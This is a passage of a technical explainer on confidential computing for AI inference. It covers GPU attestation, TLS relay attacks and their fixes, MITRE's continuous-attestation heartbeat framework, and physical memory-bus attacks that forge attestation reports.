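Each GPU needs its own report, so a server with eight GPUs produces eight, plus one from the processor. Spina and colleagues treat a failure by any GPU as a failure of the whole machine. One of their required fields confirms that confidential mode is on "with memory encryption enabled," but this wording is too strong for Hopper GPUs, which almost certainly leave their own memory unencrypted.

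Separate reports create an opening for a dishonest host, which might combine a genuine processor report with an old one from a GPU elsewhere. To prevent this, the framework derives the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's. In simplified form:

processor nonce = H("CPU" ‖ n ‖ k)

GPU nonce = H("GPU" ‖ n ‖ k)

Here n is the verifier's random number and k is the public key of the connection to the user. The verifier has both, so it can calculate the GPU nonce itself and reject a report that contains any other value.

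The shared nonce ties both reports to one session, but it doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to that virtual machine, because anyone who knows n and k can calculate the nonce and send it to a different GPU. Evidence of the attachment has to come from the virtual machine's own software, which collects the GPU's report and sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. In RFC 9334's terms, the virtual machine is the lead attester of a composite device. The virtual machine's measurement therefore needs to cover the software that checks the GPU, especially because NVIDIA's driver lets users switch the GPU on by hand without a check.

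### Who else the customer has to trust

The path from chip to customer may include parties other than the chip manufacturer. Spina and colleagues sort these paths into three types of trust anchor.

| Type | How the customer gets a verdict | Whom the customer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | The customer follows the certificates to the manufacturer's root | The manufacturer, as a maker of chips |
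| B, provider-mediated | The cloud provider performs part of the check and usually signs the result | The manufacturer and the cloud provider |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the manufacturer signs the result | The manufacturer, as a maker of chips and as the operator of a service |

The framework does not rank them, but type B is much less useful to a customer who wants protection from the cloud provider, because the provider both runs the TEE and declares it genuine. Type C adds no new company to trust, and a manufacturer that wanted to cheat could already certify a fake chip. But an online service can fail, and it may be easier for an attacker to reach than a root key kept offline.

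Spina and colleagues expect end users to accept only type A by default, since users seldom choose the cloud provider. But their example of an AI service uses type A for the processor and type C for the GPU. A user who followed the default would have to reject that service unless it also provided the GPU's certificate chain.

Even type A may require trusting more components than the manufacturer claims. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* models attestation in TDX mathematically. When the model included the initialization phase, the components in Intel's claimed trusted computing base were not enough to guarantee integrity, freshness or secrecy. Earlier studies had modeled only the attestation protocol and missed this.

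All three types also assume that nobody has stolen a signing key.

### A valid report from the wrong machine

The prompt can still go to an attacker even if the report is genuine, the reference values are correct and premise 4 holds. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, shows that a server has the private key for a certificate in the service's name, but not whether that server is a TEE.

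Suppose an attacker redirects a user to M, an ordinary server with a certificate that the user's software accepts, while a genuine TEE, G, runs elsewhere. The service's operator could easily set up a server like M.

1. The user sends a nonce to M, which forwards it to G.
2. G returns a genuine report containing the nonce, and M passes it on.
3. The user's software finds that the signature, certificates, measurements and nonce are all correct.
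4. The user sends a prompt to M, and the attacker reads it.
5. M sends the prompt to G over a separate connection and returns G's answer.

The user gets the right answer and has no reason to suspect anything. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. The nonce does not prevent it, because the report is new.

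Transport binding ties the report to the TLS connection. G creates its TLS key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the nonce and its public key in the report. The user's software hashes the same nonce with the public key of the server it has reached, then compares the result with the hash in the report. If that server is M, the hashes differ and the software closes the connection before sending the prompt. M cannot edit the report without invalidating the signature. If M presents G's public key as its own, it cannot complete the TLS handshake (the opening exchange of a connection) without G's private key.

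*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) had already described this kind of relay. Its design, RA-TLS, places the binding information in the server's certificate, so developers hardly have to change their TLS software. The certificate exists before the user connects, however, so designs of this kind do not provide a fresh report for each session (Sardar, 2025).

### When the bound key leaks

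The binding is only as good as the secrecy of G's private key. Gu and colleagues set out what an attacker needs for a successful relay, using three resources:

- T is the ability to pass the check of the service's identity, for instance with its certificate key.
- R is access to a running TEE that the user's software would accept, in a form that lets the attacker recover the prompt.
- B is a copy of the secret that belongs to the key in the report.

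Having T and R, or T and B, is enough for a relay, and with T and B the relay can run on an ordinary server. Many designs use one long-lived private key both to identify the service and to tie the report to the connection, so anyone who steals that key gets both T and B.

Gu and colleagues propose TLSLatch, which ties the report to the server's share of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, a value the server creates for a single connection. An attacker then can't copy the receiving end with a stolen certificate key alone, but an attacker with T and R still could. In their own tests, small requests took 57% to 66% less time with TLSLatch than with an existing design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

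*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines designs that send the report during the TLS handshake. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding the report. These use the client's nonces, an early key value, the server's public key and various combinations, and all seven allow relays.

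In Sardar and colleagues' model, the attacker can obtain the private TLS key that the TEE's software uses. The TEE is supposed to protect that key, but an attacker can learn a key without reading the TEE's memory. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that made them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, and an attacker may be able to guess a key made from such numbers. AMD's firmware signs whatever the software puts in REPORT_DATA, so a genuine report can contain a compromised key. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that the flaw broke any particular system.

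Binding to the server's public key therefore stops an attacker who lacks the private key, but not one who has it. This is hard to fix if the report is sent partway through the handshake, because the keys that encrypt the prompt depend on the whole handshake and the report cannot include them. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, so that software can bind it to a secret that only the two ends of that connection share.

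The finding received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In July 2026, the developers of an IETF proposal for attestation during the handshake withdrew it, and in September the company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. Cocos AI, another affected vendor, says in *TLS and TEEs* that the researchers' list of vulnerable systems also included Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Sardar and colleagues still considered both vulnerable in September.

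They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because its severity score is higher than those of attacks such as TDXdown. This comparison is not very convincing, because a severity score rates one flaw, not the maturity of a technology, and TEE.fail has no score at all. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That distinction is fair and means the flaw can be fixed, but a fix does little to help a user whose prompt has already gone to the wrong machine.

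Other formal results are more favorable. *PRA-TLS* (2026) used a similar tool, Tamarin, and found no successful relay against its own design. Such a proof covers only the attacker and assumptions in the model, so a design can pass one analysis and fail another that allows for a leaked key. According to Sardar (2026), the new group on attested TLS is the first at the IETF with formal analysis in its charter.

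### The right software on someone else's machine

A related attack sends the user to a real TEE that belongs to somebody else. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that Intel's version of RA-TLS and a proposed IETF successor use the report in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the user learns that some TEE is running the approved software but not whose TEE it is.

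If two companies run the same open-source serving program, their measurements may be identical, and an attacker could divert one company's users to the other's server. This would do limited harm if every TEE were sound, but an attacker who had compromised a single TEE anywhere could divert users of the same software to it. Clients can prevent this by checking the server's ordinary certificate as well as the report.

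### Gateways and browsers

Large services rarely let users connect directly to the machine that runs the model. A gateway usually ends the TLS connection, reads the request and forwards it over a new connection. The user then sees the gateway's public key, which doesn't match the one in the TEE's report. Spina and colleagues say that this affects most real-world deployments, and suggest three remedies:

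- A simpler load balancer can forward the encrypted connection without opening it. The operator can then no longer route requests by their content.
- The user's software can encrypt the prompt a second time, with a key from the TEE's report. The gateway opens only the outer layer. Gu and colleagues cite an Alibaba service that does this.
- The operator can attest the gateway too. The user still has to trust that the gateway works correctly, so this is weaker.

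TLS 1.3 also lets returning users send data in their first message, before the handshake finishes. An attacker who captures that message may be able to resend it to another machine in the same pool, so the framework requires operators to disable this feature or reject the early data on attested connections.

Someone using a chat service in a web browser may have no way to check a report. Lee, António and Khan (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, noted that browsers did not support attestation in the TLS handshake and proposed that users install a separate program. If the service's own web page did the checking, the user would be trusting the service to check itself.

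### From a matching hash to safe software

A genuine report from the right machine, with a measurement that matches the reference value, shows the user which program the TEE loaded, but not whether that program is safe. If the service provider both wrote the program and published the reference value, a match shows only that the provider is running the program it meant to run.

Outsiders can search published source code for anything that saves prompts, but the TEE may have loaded a program built from different code. A reproducible build lets them check. The developer removes sources of variation, such as timestamps, so that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the program, calculate its measurement and compare it with the one in the signed report.

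A provider could still publish a clean version and give selected users a different one, along with a matching reference value. A public, append-only log of releases makes this harder to hide, because the provider cannot remove or change entries without detection. If users' software accepts only measurements in the log, every version that handles their prompts has to appear there, where researchers can see it.

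A logged program can still be malicious or contain a serious bug, so this approach depends on competent people examining the releases. Model owners may also have reason not to publish their serving code, because it can reveal the model's architecture. An owner could show the code to an independent auditor instead, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

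Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's own device. Gu and colleagues note that it runs on dedicated Apple chips instead of confidential virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. The sequence of checks is similar, though. In simplified form:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each production release to a public log.
2. A server starts one of these releases and produces a signed report with its measurements and a public key.
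3. The user's device looks for the measurements in the log and refuses to use the server if they are missing.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can decrypt it. Gateways along the way can forward the request but not read it.

If a government ordered Apple to record one person's requests, Apple could write a release that saved them, but that person's device would reject that release unless Apple put it in the log. Outside researchers could then examine it in the virtual research environment that Apple provides for running and inspecting releases. Apple could avoid the log only by subverting something else, such as the chips' signing keys or the software on the device.

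Unmitigated Risk, which is critical of much of the industry, counts Apple's system among those that deliver real privacy guarantees. The design makes secret software changes easier to detect than most designs do. But Apple has published source code for only some components, so researchers must infer much of what a release does from the compiled code, and they cannot rebuild the whole system to compare hashes.

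Apple also fills nearly every role in RFC 9334. It makes the chips, certifies their keys, supplies the reference values, and writes the software that checks them on the user's device. With TDX or SEV-SNP, a cloud provider would normally need the chip manufacturer's help or a stolen key to fake a report. Apple is both the manufacturer and the operator, so its users do not have that separation.

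## Heartbeats and repeated attestation while the model runs

Most services attest a machine once, when it starts. NVIDIA says its attestation handshake typically happens once, at startup, and then adds no delay to individual requests. Rogers (2026), in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*, points out that a workload may run for weeks after that check.

Premise 6, that the report is still true, depends on what happens in those weeks. A confidential virtual machine might pass every check on Monday and be infected with a rootkit (malware that hides in the operating system's kernel) on Tuesday. Monday's report would still have a valid signature and accurately describe the machine as it was before the infection.

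This gap between check and use can affect users as well as model owners, because software often reuses old connections. TLS lets a returning user resume an earlier session without repeating the whole handshake. Spina and colleagues warn that the user then relies on evidence from the original connection, however old it is. One of their remedies is to make such sessions expire when the next attestation is due.

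### What a repeated message can show

A heartbeat is a signed message sent at regular intervals, whose absence counts as a failure. What it shows depends on what it contains.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness signal, with no measurements | Something with the right key is still running and reachable | Any of the software |
| Repeated launch report, with a fresh nonce | The TEE is still running on genuine hardware, with the stated firmware and settings | Anything that happened to the software after launch |
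| Fresh runtime measurement | The parts examined matched their expected values at that moment | The parts not examined, and the software that took the measurement |
| Heartbeat log | What the machine reported, and in what order | Whether the reports were true |

SPDM, the standard behind the encrypted session between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU, includes an optional HEARTBEAT message that only signals liveness. The device specifies a heartbeat period when the session opens, and each end closes the session if it receives nothing for too long. The message contains no measurements, so a GPU running altered firmware could keep sending it.

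On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement stays the same for as long as the virtual machine runs, so a repeated report is not a new inspection, although people can easily mistake it for one. A verifier that requested a report every minute for two weeks would receive 20,160 reports with the same measurement, even if a rootkit were installed on the second day. TDX's runtime registers can change after launch, but only if some software measures the new code and records the measurement in them.

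Re-attestation is still useful because the verifier's standards may have changed since launch. For example, if AMD discloses a microcode flaw while a server is running, the verifier can raise its minimum microcode version and request a new report. Servers without the fix will then fail attestation.

The strictest schedule would repeat attestation for every request. In EnclaveX, attesting a virtual machine and its GPU took about 1.2 seconds, a delay many users would notice before every answer. Even on this schedule, a new launch report would not reveal the rootkit. Closing the gap requires fresh information about the running software as well as more frequent checks.

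### MITRE's three layers of evidence

The framework by Spina and colleagues is a detailed attempt to specify such checks. MITRE (2026) released draft version 0.9.6 for public review in July with Fr0ntierX, Invary and the University of Kansas. The project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, describes continuous attestation at runtime as "largely undefined". The group will use comments received by August 31 in its next revision. Two partners have a commercial interest. Fr0ntierX sells a confidential computing platform, and Invary, which Rogers heads, sells software that checks running kernels.

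The framework divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What the verifier checks | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Hardware reports, firmware versions, debug settings | Mainly at startup | Pass or fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, programs and model files | At startup, and when containers (packaged programs) start or stop | Pass or fail |
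| Runtime | Kernel structures, new processes, outgoing connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

The runtime layer is the main addition to ordinary attestation, and part of it examines the kernel. When a program opens a file, for example, the kernel looks up the code that handles the request in a list of addresses called the system call table. A rootkit can replace an address in the table so that the attacker's code runs first. The monitoring software hashes the table at startup and again at each check, and a changed hash reveals the replacement.

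This check is known to miss code attached through Linux's built-in tracing tools. An attacker with enough privileges can use these tools to attach code to almost any kernel function without changing the table. Spina and colleagues say that thorough monitoring software should also list these attachments, and software that doesn't must disclose the omission.

The rest of the runtime layer monitors programs. An inference server normally runs a few known processes and connects to a few known addresses, so starting a command shell or contacting an unfamiliar server would be suspicious. An operator who is still learning what is normal can have the system issue alerts for such events while continuing to treat the machine as trusted.

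A failure in any layer fails the whole machine, but the framework lets operators leave layers out, and a missing layer does not affect the overall verdict. A machine with no runtime checks can therefore report the same "pass" as one with all of them. To tell the two apart, the relying party has to read the accompanying metadata, which must list the active layers.

### One heartbeat from start to finish

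The framework splits the work among several components. The verifier, which it calls the appraiser, runs inside the TEE or at a higher privilege level within the same protected hardware. Checking a kernel may mean examining gigabytes of memory, too much to send elsewhere every minute, and the raw readings could reveal private details of the workload. Only the verdict leaves the machine. In simplified form, each heartbeat involves the following steps:

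1. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects the latest readings.
2. The verifier compares them with the reference values and reaches a verdict.
3. A component called the publisher signs a message containing the machine's identity, the verdict, a counter and the time.
4. The relying party checks the signature and rejects the message unless its counter is higher than the last one it saw.
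5. If the verdict is a pass, the machine keeps its access to keys and other services. If it is a fail, the relying party revokes that access and can block the machine's traffic. A fail also cancels every earlier assurance about the machine, even one that had not yet expired.

The publisher's signing key has to come from inside a TEE, and an attestation report must contain a hash of the matching public key. This works much like transport binding. The relying party checks the report once and can then recognize later heartbeats from the same protected source.

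The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old passing result. If the relying party has accepted message 1,042, it will reject another copy of message 1,041 or 1,042. A gap in the numbers can also show that a message went missing. If message 1,043 reported a failure and somebody blocked it, the relying party could notice the gap when 1,044 arrived. The framework only requires the relying party to reject numbers no higher than the last one it accepted, so the relying party would have to add its own rule about gaps.

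MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) acknowledges that cryptography cannot force a compromised publisher to report a breach, so the relying party also has to treat missing messages as a failure. The publisher applies a timeout to the machine, with a recommended limit of twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds by default. The relying party has a similar timeout for the publisher.

A relying party that has just learned of a threat can ask for an immediate check instead of waiting for the next heartbeat. After a reboot, the counter restarts and the machine must repeat full attestation, because the relying party may not carry over trust from the previous session. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine with a fresh one rather than repairing it.

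Some of these ideas are already reaching products. Help Net Security's *Amutable Foundations is a Linux system with no SSH* (2026) describes a system in private preview whose machines send signed reports at regular intervals and at stages such as startup. A customer can withhold secrets from a machine that no longer matches its declared configuration. The system has no package manager or remote login, so administrators can change a machine only by giving it a new signed image. This makes unapproved changes easier to recognize, because a machine should not change between images.

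### How much can leave between checks

Suppose that an attacker takes over the serving software just after a successful check and starts sending the model's weights over a 10-gigabit connection. The most that can leave is:

data lost = sending rate × (time until the alarm + time to respond)

Ten gigabits per second is 1.25 gigabytes per second, so 75 gigabytes can leave in the 60 seconds between checks, which is about half of a 140-gigabyte model.

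The attacker can do better by silencing the publisher. The relying party then waits until 120 seconds after the last heartbeat, by which time 150 gigabytes could have left. The full model would be gone after 112 seconds. If the operator needs 10 more seconds to block the connection, another 12.5 gigabytes could leave.

Limiting outgoing traffic makes a large difference:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Lost in 60 seconds | Lost in 120 seconds | Time to send 140 GB |
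|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 75 GB | 150 GB | 112 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7.5 GB | 15 GB | 19 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 0.75 GB | 1.5 GB | 3.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 0.075 GB | 0.15 GB | 31 hours |

A text service can work within a fairly low bandwidth limit because text is small. A server producing 10,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, sends only 0.32 megabits of text per second. Streaming each token in its own message multiplies the traffic, but a limit of 100 megabits per second would still allow 1,250 bytes per token. With that limit, an attacker who silenced the publisher would get about 1% of the model before the alarm.

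A traffic limit only delays an attacker who never triggers an alarm. At 100 megabits per second, that attacker would finish copying the whole model in an afternoon. The limit also does little to protect small secrets, since a 32-byte decryption key takes only about 26 microseconds to send at 10 megabits per second.

It also matters who enforces the limit. A traffic filter inside the virtual machine is of little use once an attacker controls the kernel. A filter outside can count encrypted bytes without reading them, but the operator controls it. An operator who is the attacker doesn't need to send the weights over the network, because compromised software in the virtual machine can copy them into memory shared with the host. At 10 gigabytes per second, this would take 14 seconds. Heartbeats every minute therefore give a model owner little protection against an operator who has already broken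 into the virtual machine.

Shorter intervals reduce the loss. With a check every 5 seconds, the figures for a 10-gigabit connection fall to 6.25 and 12.5 gigabytes. But each check uses computing time, especially if it includes a new report from every GPU. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether their systems can keep up.

### What expiring keys add

Programs in a data center use credentials to prove who they are to storage systems and other services. Spina and colleagues recommend that these credentials expire after no more than two or three intervals (two to three minutes by default), and that only machines that pass their checks get new ones. A stolen credential will then stop working soon, even if nobody notices the theft or the order to revoke it never arrives.

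They also recommend releasing decryption keys only after a pass and revoking them after a failure, so that the workload "effectively becomes inert." This would be true of a program that needs the key repeatedly, for instance to open new files. But an inference server decrypts the weights once and keeps them in GPU memory. Revoking the key would stop the server from loading the model again after a restart, but it wouldn't remove the weights already in memory. Someone would also have to disconnect the server or shut it down.

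Expiring keys are more useful for prompts. A service could have users encrypt each prompt with a key that lasts two minutes, and let the machine publish a new key only after it passes another check. If the machine failed a check, users would stop sending it prompts once the current key expired, even if nobody told them about the failure. Prompts it had already received would remain exposed.

### Spot checks on the model itself

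MITRE's runtime checks mostly examine the software around the model. Hashing all the weights every 60 seconds, as often as these checks run, would be impractical because hashing a 140-gigabyte model would take about 70 seconds by the earlier estimate.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, avoid this problem by checking a few randomly chosen layers at a time. They designed their system for phones and similar devices, whose makers want to prevent resellers from replacing the installed model with an unapproved one. The model runs outside the TEE, since the secure memory in Arm's TrustZone is normally only 10 to 32 megabytes. AttestLLM works as follows:

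1. Before selling the device, the maker slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that secret test inputs produce a hidden signature, or watermark, in the layer's output.
2. A timer in the TEE requests a check after a set number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest 50 where privacy is critical, and 200 to 500 where speed matters more.
3. The TEE picks several layers at random, copies them into protected memory and runs the test inputs through them.
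4. If a watermark is wrong, the TEE resets the device. If no answer arrives in time, it stops the model.

An attacker who has changed only some layers might be lucky and escape a check. The probability of escaping every check is:

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

L is the number of layers in the model, t is the number the attacker has changed, k is the number checked each time, and r is the number of checks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that miss every changed layer.

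Consider a model with 32 layers, of which the TEE checks 4 at a time:

| Layers changed | Chance of escaping one check | Checks needed to bring this below 1% | Tokens generated by then (check every 50) | Tokens generated by then (check every 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 35 | 1,750 | 17,500 |
| 4 | 56.9% | 9 | 450 | 4,500 |
| 16 | 5.1% | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 0% | 1 | 50 | 500 |

Random checks detect a replaced model almost immediately but may take a while to detect a change to one layer. Zhang and colleagues report that AttestLLM adds 62 times less delay than the best earlier system of its kind.

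The formula assumes that the layers copied into the TEE are the ones the device is running. An attacker could keep a copy of the approved model just to pass checks while running another one. AttestLLM guards against this by monitoring the memory pages that hold the model for changes, but it trusts the device's operating system for information about those pages. A cloud customer who distrusts the host could not trust the host's software in the same way.

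AttestLLM also can't detect theft, because it only checks whether a model has changed, and copying the weights leaves them unaltered. Random sampling could still be useful inside a confidential virtual machine, where a verifier could hash a different selection of the weights each minute.

### A checker that keeps reporting success

If the verifier runs inside the protected machine, an attacker who takes over the machine may take over the verifier too. Rogers describes how a rootkit can alter what an operating system reports about itself. A verifier that relies on those reports would still issue a pass every minute, with a correct signature and a rising counter.

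How likely this is depends on where the verifier runs. Spina and colleagues allow it to run as a separate container in the same TEE, where it may share a kernel with the workload. An attacker who controls that kernel could change the verifier's readings or the verifier itself. Their framework also allows the verifier to run at a higher privilege level, such as the highest of SEV-SNP's four, where the workload's kernel cannot reach its memory. The higher level protects much better against rootkits.

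The verifier's settings also need protection, because an attacker who changed them could make the verifier accept anything. Spina and colleagues suggest including a hash of those settings in the evidence. This helps only if something the attacker does not control computes the hash and compares it with the approved value. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that an adversary might manipulate attestations covering only a few components, and argues that reliable attestation needs layers. Three of its authors also worked on MITRE's framework.

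A compromised publisher, called the "lying publisher" in the framework, causes a similar problem. Spina and colleagues argue that a publisher cannot forge evidence because it does not have the TEE's signing keys. That is true of hardware reports, but the publisher signs the heartbeat, including its verdict, so an attacker who could use the publisher's key could sign a false pass. To catch this, the relying party would need to examine evidence signed by something other than the publisher.

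### What a public log adds

The framework's other defense against a lying publisher is a public, append-only log of verdicts. If the publisher told the relying party that the machine had passed but the log contains a failure, the mismatch is what Spina and colleagues call irrefutable proof of the lie.

Comparing the log with the relying party's record can't detect a false verdict that appears in both. If a compromised verifier issues a false pass, the publisher sends it to the relying party and the log receives an identical entry, so the two records match. They also match if a publisher that falsifies verdicts writes the log entries itself. The comparison works only if the verdict reaches the log by a route that the publisher doesn't control.

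Even so, a heartbeat log can be useful after an incident. Suppose researchers discover in June that attackers have been exploiting one kernel version since March. If the log records software versions, an operator can identify every machine that reported the vulnerable version and the hours when it handled prompts. The publisher can't delete those entries later. Without a log, the operator might have to warn every customer.

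### Paused machines

The host decides when a virtual machine runs, so it can pause one between heartbeats. For example, if the host pauses a machine 5 seconds after a heartbeat and resumes it 100 seconds later, the next heartbeat arrives 105 seconds after the last one. That is within the 120-second limit, so the relying party takes no action.

Pausing the machine does not by itself expose anything, because the memory protections still apply. The relying party has to use its own clock to measure the time since the last heartbeat, because software in the paused machine can't send a warning and may be unable to measure how long it was stopped.

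If the pause lasts longer than the limit, the machine fails and should be replaced. However, the paused machine still has the weights and any credentials in memory. If it later resumes, other services must refuse those credentials, which is much easier if they have expired.

### Network faults that look like attacks

A broken cable and a silenced publisher look the same to the relying party. In a large system, ordinary faults will probably cause most of the missing heartbeats. Suppose an operator has 1,000 machines, each sending 1,440 heartbeats a day, and the network loses one heartbeat in 10,000. About 144 heartbeats will go missing every day. If the relying party acted only after two losses in a row, it would see a false alarm about once every ten weeks.

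MITRE's limit of two intervals barely tolerates one lost heartbeat. If the heartbeat due at 60 seconds is lost, the next is due at 120 seconds, exactly when the limit expires, so a slight delay would fail a healthy machine. To tolerate one lost message reliably, an operator can resend it promptly or allow a few extra seconds.

This calculation also assumes that losses are independent, which they often aren't. A faulty network switch can cut off a whole rack of machines at once, and an outage at an online verification service could affect every machine that depends on it. For such an outage, MITRE's annex recommends treating missing evidence as a failure, even when the service is at fault. It also suggests keeping a second route that checks the hardware manufacturer's certificates directly.

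Replacing hundreds of healthy machines would be expensive, and an attacker might trigger it by disrupting the network. Operators may respond by lengthening the timeout, but this gives a real attacker more time. A better compromise is for the relying party to stop sending prompts and releasing keys immediately, then wait for a check over another network connection before replacing the machine. This limits the harm from both false alarms and missed attacks, though anything already inside the machine remains at risk during the wait.

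### Attacks that leave nothing to measure

Some attacks change nothing that the runtime layer examines. Spina and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes a value in a program's memory that marks a user as an administrator. The program's code stays the same and it starts no new processes, so every check passes.

Stolen data can also leave through approved connections. An inference server has to send data to users, so its list of permitted connections must include the route to them. An attacker could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The framework monitors connections and processes but not the content of messages, and Spina and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss such hidden channels.

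AI software is also harder to monitor because much of it is written in Python, which can load or create code while running that the usual Linux measurements may not record. The framework has no standard source of information about what a GPU is doing, so its checks on running software cover the CPU side much better than the GPU, which holds the weights and most of the intermediate results.

A host that only observes leaves even less evidence. The attack on tokenizers described earlier recovers prompts from memory accesses and timing without altering anything in the virtual machine. Heartbeats would continue as normal while the host read the prompts.

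Continuous attestation may detect a rootkit that an attacker installed through an unpatched flaw, but it would miss an attack that stole data without changing the kernel or departing from the program's normal behavior. Rogers therefore goes too far in claiming that continuous attestation covers the period between a flaw's discovery and its repair by verifying whether a system is still trustworthy regardless of patches. MITRE has not yet tested the framework's defenses on a working implementation, so nobody knows how often they would catch even the attacks they target.

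### Acting on a heartbeat or its absence

A valid heartbeat with a recent pass justifies sending more prompts and renewing short-lived credentials until the next heartbeat is due. The justification is strongest when all three layers are active and the verifier runs at a higher privilege level than the workload. The relying party still has to assume that nobody has stolen the signing key. A pass lowers the probability of compromises that the checks can detect, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the host is quietly observing.

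Premise 6 is therefore easier to satisfy for users than for model owners. Before each prompt, a user can ask for a recent pass and withhold the prompt if none arrives. The model owner has already handed over the weights, so a failed check can limit further losses but cannot undo a theft.

A missing heartbeat justifies stopping prompts, withholding keys and blocking outgoing traffic before anyone knows the cause, although it does not show that an attack took place. If the operator is trustworthy, the traffic limit held and the last heartbeat check was correct to pass, the model owner can estimate the most data that could have left. At a limit of 100 megabits per second, that is 1.5 gigabytes if the last heartbeat was 120 seconds ago.

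## Physical attacks and forged reports

Premise 4, that an attestation report comes from genuine hardware, holds only while the signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to fully updated Intel servers extracted such keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attackers discussed so far lacked physical access, but a data center technician, a client running somebody else's model on its own premises, or an anonymous operator renting out a server at home might have it.

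### Recognizing values on the memory bus

The memory bus carries encrypted data between the processor and the memory modules. Server processors encrypt the same value at the same address identically each time, so an attacker watching the bus can recognize a repeated value without breaking the cipher.

This reveals little about data with a vast number of possible values, such as a block of model weights. It reveals much more about a signing key, because signing software processes the key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. An observer who can tell the pieces apart may be able to reconstruct the key.

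Access checks and AMD's Ciphertext Hiding don't help here, because an observer on the bus doesn't ask the processor for anything.

### Four attacks on server memory

Three of the four main attacks use an interposer. A passive interposer only observes traffic, while an active one alters it. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Target | Access | Products affected | Equipment cost | Result |
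|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Size information stored on the memory module | Active | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 bus | Active | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; replay of encrypted data |
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 bus | Passive | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
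| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 bus | Passive | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

BadRAM needs no interposer. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that it makes a memory module report twice its real capacity, so two addresses can map to the same memory location. An attacker can use this to reach protected memory. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment cost $10, compared with $50 for Battering RAM.

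Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM gets around them. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, then begins redirecting addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace.

WireTap extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. The paper suggested faster memory buses as one defense, SecurityWeek reports, but TEE.fail later succeeded against DDR5, which is faster than DDR4. After Chuang and colleagues reported TEE.fail, Intel said that the two earlier attacks applied only to its 3rd-generation Xeon servers, while TEE.fail applied to the 4th and 5th generations and Xeon 6.

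TEE.fail cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment to observe a memory bus. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, which puts the attack within reach of hobbyists.

Accounts differ on how long the attack takes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15. The attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel. The server's operator already does, but a technician or burglar might not.

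Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys on AMD's Zen 5 processors despite Ciphertext Hiding. Those keys belonged to a cryptographic library running inside the confidential virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, which exposes the keys to this kind of attack. On AMD systems, a separate security processor signs the attestation reports.

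### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen prompt

An attacker can read prompts from the bus only while monitoring it, but can keep using a stolen attestation key after removing the equipment. With that key, the attacker can sign reports for any number of unprotected machines.

A model owner's key broker may require an attestation report before it releases the decryption key for the weights. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could forge that report on an ordinary server.

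| What the broker checks | What the forged report contains |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The broker's own fresh number |
| Measurement | The approved value, which is often public |
| Public key for the connection | The ordinary server's key |
| Signature | A valid signature, made with the stolen key |
| Certificate chain | Genuine certificates for the machine that lost the key |

The forged report passes every check, so the broker sends the decryption key for the model weights to an unprotected machine. Transport binding works as designed, but it secures a connection to the attacker.

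The researchers also forged a TDX report with meaningless measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compares measurements against reference values would have rejected the report, but a forger can just as easily insert the approved values.

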